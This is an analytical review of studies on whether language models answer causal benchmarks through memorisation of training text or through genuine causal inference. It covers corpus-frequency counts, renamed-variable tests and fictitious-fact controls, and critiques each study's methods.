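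Some researchers have used similar tests to argue that memorisation does not explain their results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 draw whole networks from information about the variables. Normally this meant each variable's name, description and distribution. To test for contamination, they gave o3 only the names, or only the descriptions, or everything in a scrambled order. The table gives the SHDs, with the score of an empty graph in the bottom row for comparison:

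| Information given to o3 | Asia | Child | Insurance | Alarm | Hailfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.0 | 27.3 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 118.7 |
| Descriptions only | 0.0 | 31.3 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 119.8 |
| Everything, scrambled | 0.0 | 24.8 | 37.4 | 48.4 | 97.8 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 21.6 | 35.6 | 41.8 | 76.8 |
| *No arrows drawn* | 8 | 25 | 52 | 46 | 66 |

(Hailfinder is a weather-forecasting network with 56 nodes. The SHDs ignore the direction of an arrow where observational data could never settle it.)

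Zhang and colleagues reason that a model that had memorised a graph could rebuild it from the variable names alone. Since o3 did much worse on the larger networks when given only the names, they conclude that it normally relies on "genuine relational reasoning". The first step is sound for a fully memorised graph. If o3 could have retrieved a full copy of Hailfinder, the names should have been enough, and its answer would not have had more errors than an empty graph.

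The second step is weaker. On Alarm, removing everything but the names raised the SHD only from 41.8 to 43.8, and neither score is much better than that of a graph with no edges. Performance on Alarm was therefore too poor to show whether reasoning or memory was responsible. Where the descriptions did help, as on Hailfinder, they may have helped o3 apply facts it already knew about the weather. That would be recall of domain knowledge, which none of these tests can separate from inference.

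On Asia, o3 made no errors in any version, and the names-only result points towards memorisation, if anything. Medical knowledge is enough to connect smoking with lung cancer, but the name "either" doesn't show which two of the network's three diseases that node combines. To get everything right from the names, o3 had to pick the correct two, route their effects on breathing through "either", and give bronchitis its own arrow. It might have worked this out, but it wouldn't have needed to if it had already seen the graph.

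KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, probed GPT-5.2 in two other ways. The DMCD system has the model draft a causal graph from descriptions of the variables and then revise it using statistical tests on data. They evaluated it on a simulated chemical plant (the Tennessee Eastman process), weather station measurements, and computer system records. For each benchmark, they asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from the paper the benchmark came from. Every completion was plausible but wrong. They also showed GPT-5.2 the variable descriptions and asked which paper had used the dataset for causal discovery. It either said it couldn't tell or named a real but incorrect paper.

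These failures make it less likely that GPT-5.2 knew the papers well, but they are weaker evidence about whether it knew the graphs. GPT-4 could name nearly all of Alarm's nodes but few of its arrows, so a model's memory of one part of a source is a poor guide to its memory of another. A model could also know a graph from another document without knowing any of the original paper's text.

KaPatel and colleagues therefore also tested DMCD on the chemical plant without the variable descriptions, leaving only the labels used in the published graph (X1, X2 and so on). Its F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. So GPT-5.2 could not retrieve the graph from its labels, but it might still have linked a memory of the graph to phrases like "reactor temperature", which the test removed.

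For the other datasets they did the reverse, replacing the names with neutral labels, heavily rewording the descriptions and leaving out the dataset's name. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on the weather data, and fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49 on two versions of one computer dataset. This is better evidence than the failed probes, because the scores stayed mostly intact without the wording most likely to trigger recall. It is evidence against recitation of a particular graph but not against the use of domain knowledge, since a model that has read about sunlight and temperature can still recognise them from a reworded description.

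### Does the ability to recite explain the test answers?

Even if a model can recite a test dataset, that doesn't show it relied on memory in the causal test, because the two tasks use different prompts. An early example of a dataset probed this way is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which are pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature. The task is to say which is the cause. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lists three studies that had used the pairs to test GPT models. In one of these, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues also probed GPT-4's memory of the dataset, and the model reproduced 61% of the cells and 25% of the rows.

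That is far too much to be chance, so the dataset was very probably in GPT-4's training text. But GPT-4 didn't need the dataset to answer that altitude affects temperature, because it could have read that in many other places. The probe shows that a high score on these pairs could be partly recitation, but not how much of it was.

Tench and Demeester's results allow a rough check. They asked GPT-5-nano to recite five networks and also used it as an expert on pairs of variables from those networks. They described two variables and asked whether a causal link between them was plausible or, assuming there was one, which way it ran. The prompts allowed for both direct and indirect causes.

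| Network | What GPT-5-nano could recite | Correct on direction | Correct on existence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | everything except "either" | 100% | 68.4% |
| Sports (football results) | 2 of 15 arrows | 100% | 91.7% |
| SimSUM (respiratory illness) | 5 of 16 nodes | 100% | 76.0% |
| Alarm | nothing (an empty list) | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| Property (UK housing investment) | 2 of 27 nodes, no arrows | 83.9% | 43.9% |

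Asia doesn't stand out in GPT-5-nano's results, although it should if recitation had produced the answers. The model got every question about direction right on Asia, Sports and SimSUM, and it did better on Sports and SimSUM than on Asia when asked whether a link existed. Some of its mistakes on Asia may involve "either", the one node it left out when reciting the network, but it should have made few others if it had consulted the graph it could recite.

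The comparison is loose. It covers only five networks, and Tench and Demeester mostly asked about pairs on which their statistical algorithms disagreed, so the questions may have been harder for some networks than for others. They also gave the model extra hints for Alarm. The empty list doesn't prove that the model remembered nothing of Alarm, particularly as GPT-4 had named all the nodes. But the results suggest that GPT-5-nano answered most of these questions from general knowledge about football, illness and so on, including the questions about a network it had almost entirely memorized.

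## Checking causal answers against searchable training data

Recall probes on closed models, such as asking GPT-4 to recite the Alarm network, give only indirect evidence of what the training text contained. For a few open models, researchers can search the text itself. The research institute Ai2 trained OLMo on Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens. The BigScience project trained BLOOM on a collection called ROOTS, and the Pythia models were trained on The Pile. Anyone can, for example, count how often Dolma links smoking to lung cancer and then ask OLMo whether smoking causes lung cancer.

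Ai2 (2025) describes a simple use of such counts. Yuan He's team at Oxford noticed that a language model often favours one of two equivalent sentences, such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" and the same sentence with the names swapped. The team compared OLMo's preferences with the number of times each name occurs in Dolma and found that the preferences tracked these counts. The team would have had to guess the counts for GPT-4.

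### Counting causal statements

*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison for causal relations. The figures here come from its first version, posted in 2024 as *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. The study used OLMo and BLOOM models with about seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

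The researchers searched Dolma in three ways. First, they looked for exact matches to 21 phrasings, such as "X causes Y" and "Y is a result of X". Second, they searched more loosely for X, then a causal verb, then Y, within a short stretch of text. Finally, they searched for passages similar in meaning to "X causes Y".

The two looser methods often got the direction wrong. For example, a search for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order found a passage that listed smoking among the causes of lung cancer. The similarity method was even worse: it gave "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Exact matching is more trustworthy, although it misses any phrasing not on its list of 21, one of which reverses cause and effect. Exact matching was also the only method the ROOTS search tool supported.

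Feng and colleagues took their relations from six causal graphs and two databases. The graphs are Insurance from bnlearn, one about Arctic sea ice, and four tiny medical ones. ConceptNet is a database of general knowledge, and CauseNet collects causal claims from the web. Exact matching gave these totals:

| Source of the relations | Correct, in Dolma | Incorrect, in Dolma | Correct, in ROOTS | Incorrect, in ROOTS |
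|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six causal graphs | 28,812 | 1,127 | 814 | 118 |
| ConceptNet (1,900 relations) | 41,407 | 3,410 | 1,176 | 131 |
| CauseNet (814 relations) | 949,427 | 107,070 | 24,591 | 4,236 |

There are between 6 and 26 correct statements for every incorrect one. For smoking and lung cancer, Dolma contains 13,652 correct statements and 99 incorrect ones, though some of the 99 may be headings like "Lung cancer causes: smoking". A model could therefore do well on these questions by repeating whichever statement appeared more often in its training data, without inferring anything.

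### Does accuracy rise with frequency?

For each pair of variables, Feng and colleagues asked the models "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?", and took the majority of ten answers. They grouped the relations by how often the training text stated them, and correlated each group's frequency with its average accuracy. They reported two coefficients, which both run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how consistently accuracy rises with frequency.

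| Model and questions | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, six causal graphs | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, ConceptNet | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BLOOM, six causal graphs | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 0.01 | 0.69 |

BLOOM tended to do better on the more frequent relations in CauseNet, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.69. The Pearson coefficient for the same data is only 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' description of the correlation as strong throughout. Pearson measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it can be this much lower if the first hundred mentions of a relation help a model far more than later ones.

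BLOOM's answers also leave little success to explain, because they were about as accurate as guessing. With three worked examples in the prompt, it got 50% of the ConceptNet questions and 51% of the CauseNet questions right. ROOTS contains fewer exact statements of the ConceptNet relations than there are relations, so BLOOM may never have read many of them in that form. OLMo got 71% of the questions right in both sets.

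These coefficients describe groups of relations, and averaging within a group hides the variation between its members. Frequency may therefore be a much poorer guide to whether a model gets a single relation right than to its average accuracy across a group.

The correlation between how often a causal relation appears in the training data and how accurately a model answers questions about it might also be confounded. People write most often about causal relations that are well established and easy to describe in common words, and those same properties would make the questions easier for a model that reasoned about causes.

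### Invented causes

To get around this, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between imaginary things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations between the sentences of 100,000 documents from Dolma, then fine-tuned OLMo (trained it a little further) on the result. Each relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions (Pearson correlation of 0.97).

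This is much better evidence than the counts for real relations, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves. The relations were invented, so none was better established and therefore more obvious than another, and OLMo had no earlier knowledge of blaonges. So repetition itself made the model's causal answers more accurate.

The 0.97 is based on only four averages, one for each frequency. It measures how closely they fit a straight line, not how steeply accuracy rises. The frequencies also can't be used as thresholds for ordinary training, because a hundred relations with 1,000 mentions each come to one mention per document, far denser than anything in Dolma.

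The documents contained no evidence about blaonges except the statements themselves, so OLMo could answer only by remembering them. The experiment shows that recall is enough to produce correct causal answers, but it doesn't test whether OLMo could also have inferred a relation from evidence.

Feng and colleagues then kept 1,000 mentions of each true relation and added up to 1,000 statements that either reversed or denied it. OLMo's confidence in the true relation, measured as the share of its answers that were "yes", fell as the contradictions increased, with a correlation of −0.91 for reversals and −0.89 for denials. In five of six comparisons using real relations, confidence also fell as the proportion of reversed statements rose, with correlations from −0.66 to −0.98. In the sixth, BLOOM on CauseNet, the correlation was +0.58.

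Losing confidence is reasonable when the only evidence about blaonges is contradictory. It would be less reasonable for smoking and lung cancer, because a reader who understood the evidence could dismiss a sentence that had them backwards. The correlations for real relations suggest that the models don't fully dismiss such sentences. But these correlations are confounded in the same way, since people probably contradict each other more about relations that really are doubtful.

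Another of their results is harder to explain by repetition. They took 100 relations from each database and had GPT-4o write scenarios in which the relation would or wouldn't hold. For example, soaking in a hot spring causes relaxation, but not if the water is uncomfortably hot. This is how often two of the models answered "yes" to the ConceptNet relations:

| Model | No scenario | Supporting scenario | Opposing scenario |
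|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 90% | 95% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 96% | 35% |

A model that could only repeat "hot springs cause relaxation" would have ignored the scenario, but GPT-4o usually changed its answer, and did so more often than OLMo. This may not have taken much causal inference, because the scenarios can reveal the answer. The hot spring scenario, for example, includes the detail that the bather feels uncomfortable. GPT-4o had also written the scenarios itself.

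### Evidence without the causal statement

The blaonge documents stated every relation outright. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on descriptions of 100 fictional events that left out causal statements but gave other information, such as "event 3 preceded event 8". A reader can deduce from this that event 8 didn't cause event 3, but not that event 3 caused event 8.

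In one version, the text always mentioned the earlier event first. The researchers then tested the model on pairs that really were cause and effect. It chose the true relation 93% of the time when the test wording also put the cause first ("X causes Y"), but only 2% of the time when the wording put the effect first ("Y is caused by X"). The model had learned which name came first in a sentence. A test that always named the cause first would not have revealed this shortcut.

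Shuffling the order of the names reduced the problem, but the model then tended to treat "X happened before Y" as if it meant "X caused Y". It correctly deduced from times and places that some events had not caused others, but it had trouble with counterfactual statements, such as "if event 3 had not happened, event 8 would not have happened". Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better. Joshi and colleagues conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states explicitly.

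*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on descriptions of an invented world in which simple true-or-false rules connect causes to effects. The models learned the individual rules but struggled to combine them into causal chains they had not seen.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered new counterfactual questions, but its training text included many worked answers about similar systems. All three experiments also concern what a model can work out from its training text. A model that can't connect two facts from that text might still connect them when both are in the prompt.

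### Sentences from The Pile

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, found no benefit from having seen a sentence in training. They took sentences that appear in The Pile from the conclusions of medical abstracts on PubMed. For comparison, they collected similar sentences from abstracts published after 2024, which none of their models could have seen. Including paraphrases written by GPT-4o-mini, the dataset had 18,366 sentences.

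The models had to classify each sentence as claiming a direct cause, a conditional cause (one hedged with a word like "may"), a correlation, or no relationship. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Model | Trained on The Pile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | yes | 24.8% |
| Pythia 7B | yes | 25.1% |
| Pythia 12B | yes | 23.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | yes | 17.5% |
| Dolly 7B | yes | 24.0% |
| Dolly 12B | yes | 21.2% |
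| Qwen 7B | no | 32.8% |

(GPT-J is an open model and not one of OpenAI's. The Dolly models are versions of Pythia with extra training in following instructions.)

For the models trained on The Pile, accuracy on old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. In a second test, the models chose between an original sentence and its paraphrases. They picked the original 24.8% of the time, and chance would give 25%.

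Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues infer that the models fail because they lack a structured representation of causes, not because they have read too few examples. The scores are too low to support this. About 42% of the original sentences claim no relationship, so a program that always answered "no relationship" would have beaten every model in the table. Models that are guessing will do equally badly on sentences they have read and sentences they haven't, so the comparison could hardly have detected any benefit from having read a sentence before.

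The Pythia models were slightly more uncertain about paraphrases than about original sentences, although they were no more accurate on the originals. They may have weakly memorized the original text, or GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases may be written less like medical abstracts.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

The two corpus studies used different tasks. A model that has memorized the sentence "smoking causes lung cancer" can answer the question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" In the classification test, the prompt already contained the sentence, so having memorized it wouldn't help. The model had to identify which causal claims were "conditional", and The Pile doesn't label its sentences that way, so even a model that had memorized every abstract on PubMed might fail.

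The two studies also differed in how they measured exposure. Feng and colleagues compared relations that the training text states rarely or never with others that it states thousands of times. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues only distinguished sentences in The Pile from sentences outside it, and a particular sentence from a medical abstract is unlikely to recur often. They acknowledge this, citing earlier work which found that models need a hundred or more exact repetitions to memorise text reliably. A model can also lose what it learns from a few exposures. Ai2 describes an experiment in which Hoyeon Chang and colleagues restarted OLMo's training from a saved point and added new facts, which the model learned and later forgot.

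So despite the null result, repetition could still strongly affect answers to questions about the direction of a cause. One could test this directly by giving the Pythia models Feng and colleagues' questions and counting the relevant statements in The Pile.

### From small open models to GPT

Repetition very probably has the same effect on GPT models. They learn in the same way, and GPT-4's recitations of the test networks show that it retains some of its training text in detail.

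The amount of repetition OLMo needs to remember a causal relation probably differs from what GPT models need. Feng and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally did better on causal questions than smaller versions of the same model, and they suggest that larger models memorise more. GPT-4o might therefore remember a relation that is too rare for OLMo to remember. On the same questions, OLMo got 71% right, while GPT-4o got 82% on ConceptNet and 90% on CauseNet. GPT-4o might have remembered more, reasoned better, or both, and we can't tell which from its total scores.

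Of these results, the failures apply least to GPT models. Pythia's inability to classify sentences is no reason to expect GPT-5.6 to fail at it, and Llama 2 made its mistakes about event order when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

Dolma could serve as a rough substitute for OpenAI's private training text, since both presumably contain much of the public web. If GPT-4o made mistakes more often on causal relations that are rare in Dolma, that would suggest GPT-4o also relies on recall. But this would again be only a correlation, and relations that people seldom write about may also be the hardest to work out.

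## Keeping the causal structure and changing the words

Researchers can ask a model the same question twice and change only the names of the variables. The causal graph and the numbers stay the same, so the test doesn't compare easy relations with hard ones.

One question in CLadder, a 2023 set of about 10,000 program-generated yes/no questions, is whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring, given that it rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of those who do. The correct answer is yes, and it should still be yes if coffee is renamed "xacx" and the alarm "msad". A model that works only from the causal graph and the numbers should score the same with both sets of names, rather than, for example, 84% with the original names and 79% with the new ones.

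### Four kinds of renaming

What a gap means depends on the new names. Suppose the original question asks whether smoking raises the risk of lung cancer:

| New names | Example | Model recites the test item | Model uses domain knowledge | Model infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | tobacco use → lung tumours | may fail | same answer | same answer |
| Nonsense names | xacx → msad | fails | has to guess | same answer |
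| Letters | X1 → X2 | fails | has to guess | same answer |
| Names that contradict the question | smoking → healthier lungs | fails | wrong answer | same answer |

Synonyms, like KaPatel and colleagues' reworded descriptions, can only reveal whether a model depends on the exact wording of a test.

Replacing variable names with nonsense words or letters keeps a model from relying on domain knowledge. Nonsense words are harder to process, because a word like "msad" is new to the model and may be split into several tokens, while statistics textbooks often use X and Y as variable names. Names that contradict domain knowledge are the most sensitive test, because a model that depends on that knowledge will be led to wrong answers and do worse than guessing.

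### CLadder with familiar, unrelated and nonsense names

CLadder has commonsense, "anti-commonsense" and nonsense questions. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, drew 1,000 of the commonsense questions and tested 13 models on them. The public dataset lacked matching versions of some questions, so they had GPT-4o write new ones and checked these by hand. For the anti-commonsense version, GPT-4o replaced the effect with an unrelated noun, so that smoking might affect ice cream sales. For the nonsense version, it replaced both cause and effect with random four-letter words. These are the accuracies of six of the models:

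| Model | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.2% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.8% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 86.9% |

Guessing would get about 50%. GPT-4o scored 34 points above that with familiar names and 29 points above it with nonsense names, so familiar names can account for only a small part of its advantage over guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did equally well with both. With 1,000 questions per version, differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

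Llama 3.1 8B most clearly needed familiar names, since it lost most of its lead over guessing without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost no gap between the original and renamed questions, but its accuracy was already low. A small gap is only informative if the model does well on the original questions.

The anti-commonsense version contradicts domain knowledge only mildly. If a question says that smoking lowers ice cream sales, for example, domain knowledge suggests no effect rather than the opposite effect. A model could also have an advantage on questions it wrote itself, but Shrestha and colleagues point out that other models' scores declined similarly to GPT-4o's. They also looked for signs that the models had memorised CLadder and found none.

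When 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers were classified by hand, the model had misread the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, taken the wrong numbers from the text in 8, and answered from intuition without calculating in 23. GPT-4o mini relied on intuition in 40 of its 100 classified errors. Familiar names should matter most when a model answers from intuition. When GPT-4o instead wrote code for a causal inference library and based its answer on the output, it got 92.5% of the commonsense questions and 89.6% of the nonsense ones right.

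### Variables that are only letters

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin and colleagues built a test, Corr2Cause, whose variables are called A, B, C and so on instead of having familiar names. Each question describes which variables are correlated, specifies that there are no others, and asks whether a causal claim about two of the variables must be true.

For example, A correlates with B, and C correlates with B, but A is independent of C. Does A cause B? Since A and C are each linked to B but not to each other, only four graphs are possible:

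| Graph | Would A and C be correlated? |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | yes |
| A ← B ← C | yes |
| A ← B → C | yes |
| A → B ← C | no |

Only the last graph fits, so A must cause B. If A and C were instead correlated but independent given B, the other three graphs would all fit. A causes B in only one of those, so the claim would not follow.

To generate the 207,972 questions, a program listed all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables and worked out the correlations each would produce. It marked a claim as valid only if the claim held in every graph with the same correlations. Variables such as A and B don't stand for anything real, so a model can't answer the questions by remembering facts about them.

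All 17 language models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Plain accuracy is misleading because only 18.57% of the claims in the dataset are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right about 81% of the time. The failures are good evidence that these early models couldn't do this kind of inference unaided, but weak evidence about newer models, which can write out a long derivation before answering.

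Fine-tuning on the training questions raised the scores, but the fine-tuned models failed again when the researchers changed the variable names or the phrasing. Even letters can become familiar to a model that trains on enough questions that use them, so a test with abstract variables should vary the labels too.

### Replacing names with X1 and X2

The largest gaps come from Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, who replaced the variables in existing questions with X1, X2 and so on. They didn't test any GPT models. Theirs ranged from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion. Besides CLadder, they used CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened otherwise, and e-CARE, a set of commonsense questions about causes and effects. The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points:

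| Test | Models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | Models with 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 27.0 | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 11.1 | 18.1 |

(The averages for smaller models on CRASS and e-CARE leave out one that gave the same answer every time.)

Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without familiar words. Some of their detailed results fit this. Among the smaller models, the CLadder gap was 21.3 points for questions about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, topics with many causal claims in the training data. For questions about water, the models did 8.8 points better with the names removed. Among question types, the gap was largest, at 10.7 points, for questions directly about whether one thing raises the chance of another, the form in which people usually state causal facts.

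The gaps on CRASS and e-CARE are much less informative, because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in those questions, including the nouns needed to answer them. Someone with a perfect grasp of cause and effect would also lose marks, because they couldn't say what would have happened if X1 had fallen on X2 instead of X3 without knowing that these are a glass, a pillow and a stone floor.

CLadder questions supply probabilities, so in principle they can still be answered after the words are changed, but the replacement procedure damaged some of them. In the coffee question, the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink" or "coffee", so the model read about people who "drink coffee" and then had to say whether "X2 coffee" would increase the chance of "ringing X1". In another printed example, the original question asks about freckles, which the program replaced with X3, but the new version asks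 about X2, the replacement for "treatment". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that the procedure sometimes produces mildly ungrammatical phrases. The damage in these examples is more serious, though they come from the questions on which one model's confidence fell the most.

To show that bad grammar wasn't the main cause, they applied the same procedure to CLadder's nonsense questions and found an average gap of about zero. But on those questions two of the five models gave the same answer nearly every time, and the other three scored close to chance, so even badly garbled text could hardly have lowered the models' accuracy. Another of their controls, CLadder's questions about observation, has the same problem. The gap there was −0.4 points, but the models scored only 50.8% with the original names.

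The way models had to answer probably matters even more. Yu and Zhou scored them on an immediate yes or no, with no room for calculation, while Shrestha and colleagues only required a yes or no at the end. Both teams tested DeepSeek-V3 on intervention questions:

| Study | Familiar names | Changed names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues (nonsense names) | 87.3% | 86.3% | 1.0 |
| Yu and Zhou (X1, X2) | 65.0% | 54.8% | 10.2 |

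The studies also used different selections of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that DeepSeek-V3 can usually do without familiar names when it can calculate before answering, and relies on them when it must answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fits this pattern. Its gap on CLadder in Yu and Zhou's test was 3.2 points, about half the average for the other large models, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

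When the prompt included five worked examples with ordinary names, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 72.2% of the renamed intervention questions right. That was higher than the 64.0% it had scored on the original questions without examples. So it had failed earlier on X1 and X2 at least partly because it wasn't using an ability it had.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

Researchers can also keep the words nearly the same and change the correct answer. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of questions about the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. The answer is no when the question is whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and yes when it is whether the monsoon causes both more umbrella sales and traffic jams. They put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test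 set, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get every test question wrong.

Other pairs reverse the answers. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during the city's budget week, and budget week doesn't cause both. Without such pairs, a model could learn that one phrasing always goes with "no".

Wang and colleagues tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, before and after different kinds of fine-tuning. Confounder questions are about a common cause, chain questions about a mediator, and collider questions about a common effect.

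| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped from the training objective | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

They attribute the low scores after answer-only training to matching by similarity. But a model that consistently did this would have scored close to zero, and this one scored about as well as it had before training. It seems mostly to have learned little from the answers.

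Training on written reasoning helped a lot. The reasoning applied the causal graph to the question, for instance by stating that no path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams. Putting irrelevant sentences before the reasoning in the training examples lowered accuracy by about 16 points on average, or 9 if the researchers gradually dropped the reasoning from the training objective. So wording that had nothing to do with causes still affected the model.

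CausalFlip can't separate inference from recall, because the test questions include neither the graph nor any data. To answer correctly, a model has to know something about umbrellas and traffic. High scores show that it can apply this knowledge to the right question despite misleading similarities. That ability is useful, but it doesn't require deriving a causal relation from evidence.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

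Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* that GPT-4o often can't set aside its prior knowledge when the information comes as a story. This contrasts with its low gap on CLadder, which might suggest that it can do so easily.

In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness helps her think more clearly. The answer to "Did the stressful job lead to more happiness?" is yes in this story, although most people would expect the opposite. Every link is in the story, so the reader only has to follow them.

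For a more realistic test, the researchers built chains of causes from CauseNet, the database of causal claims from the web. They asked the model which effects in these chains would be atypical. They then compared 100 stories containing such effects with 100 that contained none. In one version GPT-4o wrote the stories, and in the other the researchers made them by joining sentences from web pages.

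| Stories and question | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Answer from an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, typical effect | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o, atypical effect | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, typical effect | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, atypical effect | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The drop of 33 to 39 points for direct answers is strong evidence that GPT-4o used its own knowledge when it should have used the story. Some of the errors on stories built from web sentences may be reasonable caution. One chain leads from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices, and a careful reader might doubt that sentences from unrelated pages form a single causal story. That doubt applies less to the stories that GPT-4o wrote in one piece, where the drop was nearly as large.

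In the reformulation that helped, shown in the last column, GPT-4o first listed the causal graph of the entire story, and a simple program then followed the arrows to answer the question. GPT-4o could evidently read the links correctly even when they were implausible, but the result doesn't show that it could combine them, because the program did that.

In a related experiment, Yamin and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o its own graph along with the story was much less useful. The story mentioned effects before their causes, and GPT-4o tended to take the event mentioned first as the cause, just as Llama 2 did after fine-tuning on sentences that always named the earlier event first. GPT-4o stopped doing this when it answered from the graph alone, but started again when the prompt also included the story, even though the graph was correct.

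### Passages where common knowledge doesn't help

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' prior knowledge useless rather than contradict it. They collected pairs of events that a passage links causally, gave each pair without its passage to three models, including GPT-5, and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link. The test has 4,145 passages, each with three five-option questions: what caused an event, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if events had been different.

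| | Cause of an event | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Questions that ask for a cause mostly test reading, because the passage usually says or implies what caused what. The models' scores on them are still impressive, given that the models would not have guessed the link. On counterfactual questions, which require working out something the passage doesn't describe, GPT-5 scored 19 points lower than people.

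The wrong options were of four types, and the types a model chose give some idea of what went wrong. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash missed a cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage, such as the street where a car crashed. On counterfactual questions, half of its wrong answers had no basis in the passage, compared with 29% on questions about causes. Li and colleagues interpret this as declining faithfulness to the text.

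Such errors might come from recall, since a model that stops following the passage may fall back on what usually happens, or they might be plain mistakes about a harder question. METER has no version with familiar relations for comparison, so it can't show how much of the decline is due to unfamiliar content. The filter also covered only the original pairs of events, and a model may have learned a good deal about the hypothetical events that the questions add. Repeating the relevant sentences separately in the prompt raised scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points, which suggests that overlooking the evidence explains part of the problem.

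### Real facts and their fictitious twins

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison, although it tests reasoning over documents in general rather than causal questions specifically. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious copies of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep the details consistent. For example, if an article reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers also had to add up.

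In one copy, a place called Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and its Sovereign Pact Stability Council was formed in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. The answer, eleven, can't have been in any model's training data.

They tested nine models, including GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, with GPT-OSS-120B dropping from 93.7% to 90.3%. On questions that require an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 11.8 points when the new names and numbers changed the correct answer, but barely changed when the correct answer stayed the same.

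The models rarely answered with the real facts, such as the dates of the real country instead of Velanthor's. Tighidet and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer to a reasoning question matched the answer for the real article, and got rates of 1.0% to 3.2%.

These rates are somewhat too low because they appear to average over all questions, with a zero for each question that the model never got wrong. The true share still can't be very high. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reported 1.3% of 300 questions is four questions. With ten copies of each, at most 40 of its 389 wrong answers were matches, or about one in ten.

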